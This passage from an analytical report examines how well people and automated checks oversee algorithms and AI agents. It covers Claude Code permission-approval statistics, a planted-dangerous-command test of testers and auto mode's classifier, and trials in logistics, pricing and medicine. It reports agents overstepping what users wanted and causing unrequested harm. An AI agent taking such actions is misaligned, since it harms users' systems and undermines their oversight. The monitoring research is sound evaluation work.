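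Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So users don't always intervene more as they become familiar with the tool, and less intervention can reflect a better agent.

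Active monitoring is still a reasonable explanation for some users, but the averages don't show whether the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt. Comparing the same user's interruptions per action on similar tasks, with and without automatic approval, would test this explanation much more directly.

### Why users approve 97% of commands and reject 39% of plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. The August report says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but suggests that many users are approving them by reflex.

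Like any override rate, the approval rate can't show this on its own, because most commands are safe. If five in every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects only those five. That reviewer approves 99.5% of commands and so looks more careless than the average user.

Users reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic presents as evidence that they examine plans more closely than commands. The figure does show that users don't accept everything they are shown. But they could check plans and commands equally carefully and still reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands, if plans are wrong more often. Suppose users reject 80% of unsuitable proposals and 1% of suitable ones, whether these are commands or plans. They will reject 3% of commands if 2.5% of commands are unsuitable, and 39% of plans if 48% of plans are unsuitable. It would not be surprising if nearly half of all plans needed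 changes, since a plan is a first draft and users reject it by asking for a revision.

The 97% also leaves out everything that users had approved in advance. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The people least interested in prompts had largely stopped seeing them, so the average user may check less carefully than those who still answer prompts.

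Response times would be more informative. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, Claude Code can record how long it waited for a decision and whether the decision came from a user or a stored setting. If users typically approved long, unfamiliar commands within half a second, they could hardly have read them. Long waits would be ambiguous, because the user may have been reading the command or doing something else.

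### A dangerous command planted in each session

The simplest way to measure the catch rate is to plant dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

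| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% interval about 12% to 16%), and auto mode caught 89.0%. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

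The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. This looks like approval fatigue, and it fits the finding of Epping and colleagues that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. However, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. If more of the late commands went to these testers, the rejection rate would be lower even if nobody had tired. Assigning the position of the planted command at random, and counting testers who finished before reaching it, would separate fatigue from this selection effect. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose the position.

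It also does not report the false-override rate, which is how often the testers rejected safe commands. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the rate at which users reject prompts in general, a 5% catch rate late in the session would mean that they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

The testers had less at stake than a developer at work. The code wasn't theirs, and they could sensibly assume that nothing in an environment built only for the study was worth protecting. Paid participants may also care more about finishing than about an unfamiliar project. These factors would make the catch rate lower than in real work, but others would make it higher. People who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, and because it was swapped in from outside, it probably fitted the task badly. An agent's own mistakes are harder to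 spot because they usually make some sense in context.

These influences could roughly cancel out, or one could dominate, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the catch rate among working developers. It is still strong evidence that a person can approve a prompt despite a clear warning sign, and that requiring human approval doesn't guarantee much checking. Outsiders could easily repeat the study with developers working in their own repositories, if the developers consented in general terms beforehand, because it requires changing only the text of one prompt.

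The comparison with auto mode also depends on how carefully the person reviews. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them (95% interval about 9% to 30%). In its post, Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who was approving every action carefully. The August study shows that such careful reviewers were rare among the testers, but not how well one would do against the classifier.

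### Why flagged sessions are a poor basis for comparison

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

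Users chose their mode at the time, and their reasons may have affected the risk. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to reach a live system. Auto mode also didn't work with older models, such as Sonnet 4.5, so the manual sessions may have included weaker agents that made more mistakes. Both would make manual approval look worse than it is. A session in Manual mode can also run harmful commands without a prompt if the user has approved that kind of command in advance, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest of these approvals. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from old settings rather than careless responses to prompts.

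Counting only flagged sessions creates a separate problem, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. In this invented example, the two modes are equally dangerous:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

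The pipeline might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode because sessions there are longer, or because it reacts to actions that the classifier has already blocked. It might equally flag fewer of them, and auto mode's true advantage would then be larger than it appears. Neither figure includes harmful sessions that the pipeline missed. Longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so comparing harm per action might favour auto mode.

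Grading a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, would remove the distortion from flagging. The hospital studies had a similar problem when experts re-read only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed. Random sampling would not correct for users choosing their own mode, however. To do that, researchers need something other than the user to determine the mode.

### The change of default on 14 August 2026

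The change of default does this for many people. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless someone had set a different default. Other customers kept Manual mode until a later version of the software. The rules in Anthropic's documentation and its August announcement create several groups:

| Group | Starting mode from 14 August | Role in a study |
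|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team users with no default of their own | Auto | Affected group |
| Users on these plans who had set another default | Unchanged unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch | Comparison on the same plans, but these users chose their setting |
| Teams whose administrator had set another default | Unchanged | Comparison in which the individual user did not choose |
| Enterprise plans, and access through an API key or another company's cloud | Manual at first | Comparison until their own change |

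Users can switch modes with a keystroke, so some of those whose default changed will have gone back to Manual mode. Grouping people by the mode they ended up using would reintroduce selection bias, because they chose that mode themselves. Researchers should instead compare everyone whose default changed with everyone whose default did not, whatever mode they used afterwards. They can then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in auto mode use to estimate the effect on people who used auto mode because their default changed, as Hua did for access to Fable 5.

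The parallel-trends assumption is the main weakness. Enterprise developers work in larger organisations with different rules, and a new model may change their work more or less than it changes a freelancer's. Users who had set their own default are on the same plans as the affected group, but they have stronger views about permissions. Similar results from the two comparison groups would be fairly reassuring, since each comparison is likely to fail for a different reason. Researchers could also run a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had happened a few weeks earlier.

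Other product changes leave only a short period for a clean comparison. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5, in the week of 20 July, according to its release notes (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode's classifier became free for subscribers on 7 August, which may have led some to switch early. In the week of the change itself, Claude Code also began letting the agent hand side tasks to copies of itself by default. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes the effect of this feature only if it was equally large in all groups. In the last week of August, an update let Manual users switch to auto mode directly from their approval prompts, which probably moved some of the comparison group into auto mode too. The best comparison may therefore be between the ten or so days before 7 August and the ten days from 14 August.

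A smaller experiment, limited to people who upgraded after 14 August, avoids some of these problems. Their first session after the upgrade still started in Manual mode, and their next one started in auto mode. Comparing the two sessions keeps the person and the software version the same, although the first session may also have lacked other new features.

According to Anthropic's later documentation, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283. The late groups' change could serve as a second experiment, but the early groups would be a poor comparison if the effect of auto mode was still growing among them, as it was among the early adopters in the code-review study. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, are the only group that still starts in Manual mode by design, and their work may be too unusual to represent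 anyone else's.

### What such a study should measure

The override rate for prompts can't serve as an outcome, because switching to auto mode removes most of the prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Much of that increase arises because Claude stops less often to ask for approval, so it is weak evidence of whether people pay attention.

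The most important outcome is serious harm that the user did not request, measured in a random sample of sessions from every group. Such harm is probably rare, so the sample would have to be very large. Suppose it occurs in 60 of every 100,000 sessions and the new default lowers this to 40. To detect the difference reliably with difference-in-differences, researchers would need about 430,000 sessions from each of two groups before and after the change, or 1.7 million in total. For its June report on coding, Anthropic used AI models to classify about 400,000 sessions, so classifying 1.7 million would be a large task but might be feasible.

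Plan rejections are much more common and would show how the change affects people's attention elsewhere. Users in auto mode still have to approve plans when they use plan mode. If they reject more plans after the command prompts disappear, they may be moving their effort to more important decisions. If they reject fewer, the habit of letting the agent proceed may be spreading to plans. Researchers would need to check that the new default did not also change who uses plan mode or for which tasks. Interruptions per action and the amount of review on the resulting pull requests would help show whether people check the work later instead.

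Anthropic holds most of the data for this study and has an interest in the result. It sells the product, longer unattended runs mean more use of it, and it published the August figures to explain a decision it had already made. The planted-command test and the harm comparison both favour that decision, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions the harm comparison covered. Outside researchers could do part of the work without Anthropic's help. An organisation can export its own Claude Code logs, which include accepted and rejected edits, and link them to its pull requests. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* has already used command-line records to study how long agents run between human inputs. A company whose developers moved from Manual to auto mode on a known date could compare teams that changed with teams whose administrators had locked the old setting, though few companies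 would have enough sessions to measure rare harms.

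## Warehouse packers, restockers and planners who change algorithmic instructions

Rare harms are less of an obstacle to studying oversight in logistics. Workers make thousands of small decisions a day, and the results, such as packing times and sales, appear in company records within days. A badly chosen box or a half-empty vending machine also does little damage, so randomised trials are easier to justify.

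### Why packers choose a different box

Packers at the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm is designed to waste as little space as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages.

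They distinguish two reasons for this. In an "information deviation", the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't, and so finds a better solution. A packer can see, for instance, that a coat will fold smaller than its listed dimensions. In a "complexity deviation", the packer can't or won't follow the instruction exactly, perhaps because the items fit the box in only one awkward arrangement.

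The direction of the change helps to tell the two apart. A packer who fits an order into a smaller box than the algorithm chose has clearly improved on its solution. One who takes a larger box has given up space the algorithm had saved, most likely because the packing was too difficult. But a larger box could also leave room for padding around something fragile, which would be a sensible use of information, and a log of box sizes would not show which reason applied.

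Sun and colleagues focused on switches to larger boxes. Their revised algorithm predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, orders went to either this algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Among the targeted packages, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. WashU Olin, the business school that gave the study a research prize, puts the potential savings at more than $2.6 million a year in its announcement, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020).

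The trial does not show that the packers were right to switch to larger boxes. An algorithm that learns from workers' habits can learn bad ones. If some packers take large boxes out of impatience, the revised instructions may make that standard practice. The shorter packing times suggest that the changes were mostly worthwhile, but larger boxes also use more cardboard and more space in the van.

### Why overridden cases differ from accepted ones

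Sun and colleagues also report that deviations increase packing time. Simply comparing packages with and without a deviation could not establish this, because packers deviate more often on awkward orders, which take longer to pack in any box.

The same problem affects almost any comparison of overridden and accepted instructions, because people tend to override instructions in unusual cases. Suppose an algorithm tells restockers to put ten units of a drink in each of 1,000 vending machines. In 900 of them, people buy eight units before the next visit. The other 100 are in offices that are half empty that week, and would sell an average of only four. The restockers notice and put in five units. A few of these machines then run out, so they sell an average of 3.5 units instead of 4.0.

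Each override reduced sales by half a unit and stock by five units. Directly comparing sales in the log would overstate the loss as 4.5 units, because machines where workers overrode the algorithm sold 3.5 units and the others sold 8.0.

Researchers can adjust for whatever the company recorded, such as the machine's location and past sales. But restockers often override because of something the company did not record, like the empty office, so the adjusted comparison can still be badly wrong. Sales figures also have a smaller version of the selective-labels problem, because when a machine sells out, nobody knows how many more drinks people would have bought.

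### Randomising the right to override

A company can avoid this problem by choosing at random who may override the algorithm. Both groups then have about the same share of unusual cases, and researchers compare all the cases in one group with all those in the other, including cases nobody changed.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, did this with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to restock. The trial gave workers one of three sets of rights:

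| Right to override | Inventory compared with no overrides | Sales compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Unlimited | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Workers with unlimited override rights reduced stock but also lost sales. Whether this hurt the company depends on its costs. If a machine sells 1,000 yuan of goods a week at a 30% margin, losing 1.19% of sales costs about 3.6 yuan of profit. Unlimited overrides would pay off only if the lower stock saved more than that in spoilage, transport and financing.

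The limit worked better than simply reducing the number of overrides would have. If workers had made fewer overrides of the same quality, cutting inventory by 1.28% should have reduced sales by about 0.78% (1.19 × 1.28/1.95). Zhao and colleagues found no such loss, and conclude that the limit made workers choose more carefully which products to reduce. But the study could have missed a small loss, because sales vary a lot between routes and each group had only about 184 workers if the groups were equal in size.

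The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products whose sales were still growing. The result for growing products makes sense, because past sales are a poor guide to their future sales, and someone who visits the machine may have information that isn't in the forecast. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a policy that adapts the rights to each case, and estimate that it would raise the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but they have not tested it on real workers.

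If a fault like the one in Allegheny County inflated the quantity for every product, a fixed limit would let a worker correct only two products per machine. A trial in normal conditions is unlikely to reveal this drawback. The company would need a quick way to lift the limit, and an unusual number of workers reaching it on the same day could serve as a warning.

### The effect of each override

Group averages understate the effect of an override, because workers don't change most instructions. Suppose the company in the invented example also has 1,000 similar machines where restockers may not override instructions.

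| | No right to override | Right to override |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overridden instructions | 0 | 100 |
| Average sales, all machines | 7.60 | 7.55 |
| Average sales, accepted instructions | 7.60 | 8.00 |
| Average sales, overridden instructions | – | 3.50 |

Giving restockers the right to override lowered average sales by 0.05 units per machine. They used it on 10% of machines, so if the right had no effect on sales at the other machines, each override lowered sales by an average of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 units. This is the true figure, and calculating it did not require knowing which offices were empty.

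Economists call the result a local average treatment effect. It is the average effect on the cases that people change if they have the right to, and would otherwise leave alone. In general:

effect per override = (average result with the right − average result without it) / (override rate with the right − override rate without it)

A local average treatment effect applies only to the cases people chose to override under a particular rule. This makes it useful for comparing rules, because workers limited to two overrides per machine choose different products from workers with unlimited overrides. If each override does less damage to sales under the limit, the limit has improved workers' choice of products to override. Zhao and colleagues used local average treatment effects to confirm that it had.

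The calculation also assumes that the right to override affects results only through the overrides. This would be wrong if workers who had this right spent longer at each machine and noticed other problems, such as a jammed coin slot.

In the Alibaba trial, the revised algorithm prevented a switch for 5.7% of the targeted packages and reduced average packing time by 4.5%. If all the time saved came from the prevented switches, each one saved an average of 79% of the usual packing time. That is possible if a switch means emptying the box and starting again. But the new instructions may also have made other packages easier to pack, in which case the 79% estimate is too high.

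### Blocking price changes at random

Another option is to let people propose overrides and block some at random. The log records the proposed changes even when they were blocked, so researchers can directly compare the blocked overrides with those that took effect.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials of this kind at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. Each week, for each product in each country, an algorithm forecasts demand at 15 possible discounts and chooses one. Category managers, who specialise in a part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then offer a larger discount. During the study, these changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

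Managers may know about a new trend before it appears in the sales data. But they always set the same discount for a product in every country, whereas the algorithm can respond to differences in demand.

The first trial covered nearly 33,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, Huelden and colleagues included only the less promising half of the managers' changes, ranked by how much profit margin each was likely to gain or lose compared with the algorithm's price. They also randomised similar products together. Otherwise, a customer put off by the higher price of one coat might have bought a similar, discounted coat from the trial's other group, distorting the comparison. The managers did not know about the trial, so they had no reason to propose different prices than usual.

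The second trial blocked all price changes, good or bad, for a randomly chosen part of the whole range. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days.

| Effect of blocking on products with a proposed change | First trial (least promising half) | Second trial (all changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant effect |

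The 237% makes the gain look larger than it was. Under the managers' prices, losses on some of these products offset much of the profit on others, so even a moderate gain is a large percentage of the small total.

In the second trial, Huelden and colleagues split the managers' changes by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit, while blocking the worse half appeared to increase it, though the increase was not statistically significant. The average for all the managers' decisions therefore hid useful overrides as well as harmful ones, which explains why blocking everything did not help. Similarly, a minority of the judges that Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm.

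In both trials, blocking also increased price differences between countries. This supports the idea that uniform discounts were part of the problem, because a discount that works in one country may be unnecessary in another.

However, two weeks may be too short to judge a discount. Managers sometimes lower a price because they expect to be left with too much stock. Blocking the discount raises the profit on each item sold but leaves more clothes to sell later, possibly at an even lower price. With sales 65% lower, the effect of this leftover stock could be large. Following the same products to the end of the season would show how much of the extra profit remained.

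Huelden and colleagues recommend using the predicted margin difference to block harmful changes and allow good ones. This would probably work well in normal conditions, but which corrections people can make would depend heavily on the algorithm's own forecasts. If the demand forecast for a product is badly wrong, the filter may reject the change that would have fixed the problem. Letting through a small random share of blocked changes would help reveal such mistakes and do little harm.

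### Truck repairs before and after an alert system

Most companies do not randomise overrides, so researchers have to rely on observational data. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) studies technicians who maintain about 700 heavy trucks for an American consumer-goods company. In March 2020, the company bought a tool (called PredictFix in the paper) that warns technicians when an engine is likely to break down.

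A truck produces about 4,000 sensor readings and ten fault codes a day, all of which technicians could already access. PredictFix turns the same data into a few alerts. It does not recommend a repair, so a technician who leaves the truck alone has not overridden it in the strict sense.

Technicians carried out a repair in only 36.6% of the weeks with a high-severity alert. This may look careless, but most alerts did not come with a breakdown. About 1.7% of truck-weeks had a breakdown. High-severity alerts preceded 21.4% of breakdowns, and appeared in 2.3% of the weeks without one. Hence the share of alert weeks with a breakdown was roughly:

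(0.017 × 0.214) / (0.017 × 0.214 + 0.983 × 0.023) = 14%

Even if all of these breakdowns happened to trucks technicians had left alone, nearly four in five of those trucks did not break down that week. The figures do not show how many alerts were false, because a repair may prevent the breakdown that the alert predicted. A technician may also reasonably wait if a repair is expensive that week.

To test whether the alerts influenced technicians, Harris and Yellen had to estimate how often the technicians would have repaired the same trucks without alerts. Harris and Yellen trained a model to imitate PredictFix and applied it to sensor data from the six months before the tool arrived. The radiology study lacked this kind of baseline.

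| | Rise in repair probability in the week of a high-severity alert |
|---|---|
| Before PredictFix (alert reconstructed, nobody saw it) | 8.3 points |
| With PredictFix | 26.3 points |
| Difference | 18.0 points |

About a third of the response would apparently have happened without the tool, because technicians were already reacting to the underlying sensor readings. Counting every repair after an alert as reliance would have overstated PredictFix's influence by nearly half.

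Yet neither the repair rate nor the breakdown rate changed significantly overall. Harris and Yellen suspect that the pandemic hid the tool's benefits by making repairs more expensive. Their later data start in March 2021, when parts and labour were harder to get, and they had no comparison fleet without PredictFix over the same period.

They therefore modeled each technician's decision as a trade-off between the cost of a repair now and the perceived risk of a breakdown later. From the repairs that technicians made, the model estimates both what repairs cost them and how risky they thought each truck was. The results suggest that technicians became better at predicting breakdowns. Given one truck that was about to break down and one that was not, they would have ranked the first as riskier 60% of the time without the tool and 70% with it (guessing would give 50%).

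With costs held constant, the model's estimated savings are $240 to $480 per truck per year. Nearly all of the savings come from avoiding unnecessary repairs rather than preventing breakdowns, so the absence of an alert may have been more useful to technicians than an alert.

These savings come from a simulation, not the company's accounts. The simulation assumes that technicians knew little about a truck beyond its recorded data. That is more plausible here than in a courtroom because the sensors record so much, but a technician may also have heard a strange noise or talked to the driver. If other fleets introduced the same tool on different dates, a difference-in-differences comparison would test the result without this assumption.

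The study was possible only because the company's software supplier could restore an old copy of the earlier sensor data. The company normally keeps only six months of this data because there is so much of it. A company that plans to introduce an AI tool could save a few months of records beforehand at little cost.

### Changes that nobody records

Some overrides never enter a log. For *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026), Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues worked with a Canadian forestry company whose software plans the weekly routes of about 110 trucks between more than 900 logging areas and 50 mills. Planners rarely use these plans unchanged. They know, for example, that some trucks should not go to a particular area, or that a mill does not take deliveries late in the day.

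The researchers wanted software to learn such rules from four years of plans, but planners did not always record their changes. They also adjusted plans continuously, applying their usual rules while reacting to closed roads and broken equipment. Comparing the original plan with the one the trucks followed might show that a truck skipped a logging area, but not whether the reason was a standing rule or a fallen tree.

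Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore made artificial records. They asked the planners which kinds of rule they applied most often, chose five, and had the software recalculate each week's plan with those rules added. The planners confirmed that the results looked realistic. This is a reasonable way to test whether software can learn a rule, but it cannot show how often planners apply these rules or whether their changes save money. The artificial plans also satisfy each rule in the cheapest way, while planners working by hand under time pressure may choose a worse one.

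Recording the time of each change would solve part of the problem. A planner's change on Friday to the following week's plan is more likely to reflect a standing rule, while one made an hour after a road closes is probably a reaction to the closure. Asking for a reason would also help, but only if planners take the question seriously, unlike the doctors who typed meaningless characters into drug-alert forms.

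### Amazon's plans to enforce its recommendations

Amazon is testing software that recommends how many workers each part of a warehouse needs. One of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing every few minutes and suggests whom to move. *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks, describes a July 2026 Business Insider report, based on internal documents and messages, that some managers were overriding the software or getting round it. According to Amazon's documents, the software could save nearly 7 million working hours and $193 million a year.

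Managers said the software overreacted to short dips in the number of packages and took people away from urgent work. One questioned whether it accounted for how much better a tall, strong worker was at certain tasks than a small colleague of 67. In each of these objections, managers claimed to have information that the algorithm lacked. But managers also have a motive to ignore good advice, because each is responsible for one area and may want to keep extra staff there. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* describes managers who worried that too few employees would hurt their own area's productivity.

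Amazon's documents describe the overrides mainly as an obstacle. One calls "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026, and another states that the company cannot really measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement (IT之家, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻*, 2026, a Chinese account of the same report). Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was wrong. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of American sites, that managers still made the final decisions, and that the quotations came from an early planning document.

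The argument about accuracy is half right, because when a manager rejects a recommendation to move five people, nobody sees what would have happened if they had moved. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would learn how well warehouses run under the software, not whether they would run better if managers could override it.

Enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts would answer both questions. If Amazon expands the system to dozens of sites, as the documents propose, it could also stagger the start of enforcement across them. The order of the sites would have to be unrelated to how well managers work with the software, because starting with the warehouses where they work with it best would make enforcement look better than it is.

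The pilot's own interruptions are a poor substitute. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a manager asked for it to be turned off immediately, and a product manager turned it off within minutes. Managers presumably make such requests when something is going wrong. If so, the hours without enforcement would be more difficult on average, which would make the software look better than it is.

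Counting overrides would not settle the matter either, because strict enforcement guarantees a fall in overrides even if every blocked change would have been an improvement. Yet one of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 is a fall in manual changes to staffing. Strict enforcement may also make the records less accurate. According to IT之家, Amazon's documents describe warehouses that hid working hours by editing time records, and managers who can no longer override the software openly have more reason to do the same. Amazon could instead let managers enter the change they want and, within the legal limits on tracking warehouse workers, record it even when the system refuses it, as Zalando did with its blocked discounts.

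## Field records compared with laboratory and randomised studies

Zalando could block price changes at random because a mispriced coat does little harm. Where mistakes do more harm, researchers usually test professionals on old or invented cases. They then know the right answer to every case, choose how often the AI is wrong, and decide at random who sees its advice, whereas few deployment logs have any of these three features.

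Such experiments are less realistic in other ways. Participants can't injure a patient, have no queue of people waiting for them, and use the tool for hours rather than months. The AI also has to make errors often, because someone who reads 60 cases has only a 6% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. At work, people can ignore a tool they dislike, but participants may feel they ought to use one that is obviously the point of the experiment.

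### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. They saw each X-ray either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both, chosen at random. The AI estimated the probability of each condition. The radiologists gave their own estimates and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital.

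The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

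To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues use a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* · log(odds before)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if they don't. An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect.

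Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's evidence has a strength of 4. The odds should rise to 1, a chance of 50%. With *b* at 0.5, they rise only to 0.25 × √4 = 0.5, a chance of 33%. That estimate is too cautious, but still better than ignoring the AI and staying at 20%.

If the AI's prediction instead mostly reflects a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, and so adds evidence with a strength of only 1.2, the right answer is 23%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence but gives it half weight still ends up at 33%, which is too high despite the underweighting. The version of the model that fits the data best includes both underweighting and double counting, and the double counting explains how accurate advice can make a diagnosis worse.

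The lack of real stakes doesn't seem to have made the participants careless. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays, and the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. But a bonus is a weak substitute for the fear of missing a disease, and that fear could change how much weight people give to a warning.

### Why agreement in hospitals can still be high

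In the American hospital records, radiologists and the clot detector agreed on 96.7% of scans. The radiologists could still be giving the AI too little weight, since the Dutch radiologists agreed with their software about as often without seeing its output. For example, suppose a radiologist who couldn't see the AI's output would disagree with it on 50 of 1,000 scans, and ought to switch to the AI's answer on 40 of those. If the radiologist sees the output and switches on only 17, they still agree with the AI on 96.7% of scans.

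The tasks also differ. The clot detector gives a yes or no, so it never shows the intermediate probabilities that did harm in the experiment. The experiment's cases also left more room for judgement, and radiologists matched the experts on only 73% of decisions.

Some radiologists in the experiment read the same X-ray with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The experiment can therefore measure how the AI changed their readings, which the hospital log can't.

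### Recruiters who spent longer with a worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and told them to select candidates on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew who was good at mathematics. He advertised the work as screening for a real client, which probably made it feel more like an ordinary job than most experiments do.

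Recruiters worked without AI or with an AI that was practically perfect, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time. Those with an AI knew what accuracy to expect. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications, after a practice phase.

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI took about as long, while those with the 75% AI took about 10 seconds longer. So the better AI reduced effort only compared with the worse one. The number of clicks, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly.

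His headline result is that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions. They scored about 0.2 points higher than those with the better AI on a ten-point measure that also counts how confident they were (p ≈ 0.05). The difference in right-or-wrong accuracy was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5).

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. A recruiter's decision is correct when they accept a correct recommendation or reject a wrong one, so accuracy equals (1 − *e*)·(1 − *f*) + *e·c*. The override rate gives a second equation in *c* and *f*.

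| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 74% | 53% |
| Recruiters' decisions correct | 74% | 75% |
| Implied catch rate | 52% | 95% |
| Implied false-override rate | 22% | 31% |

Recruiters with the better AI let about half of its errors through, which supports Dell'Acqua's theory much more strongly than the accuracy figures do. But the two AIs made different errors, and the worse one's may have been easier to spot. Checking how the recruiters without AI judged the applications that each AI got wrong would show whether they were.

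The same figures show that the recruiters lost accuracy more by rejecting good advice, as the radiologists did, than by relying too much on the AI. If they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%.

### A randomised rollout in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced its tool AI Consult in a way that fell between an experiment and an ordinary rollout. The tool sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the clinician completes a section, such as the diagnosis. The clinician, who makes every final decision, then sees a green tick, a yellow bell they can choose to open, or a red alert they must acknowledge before continuing.

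From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics saw these alerts. For the others, the software recorded the alerts it would have shown but didn't display them (shadow mode). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians who saw alerts with 18,990 visits to the 49 who didn't. Both groups worked in the same clinics during the same weeks, so a change of season or policy can't explain a difference between them, whereas it could have in the Polish colonoscopy study.

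A panel of 108 doctors who knew nothing about the study used written records to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool, those with alerts made fewer errors of every kind than those without.

| Type of error | Reduction with alerts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 1% to 19% |
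| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

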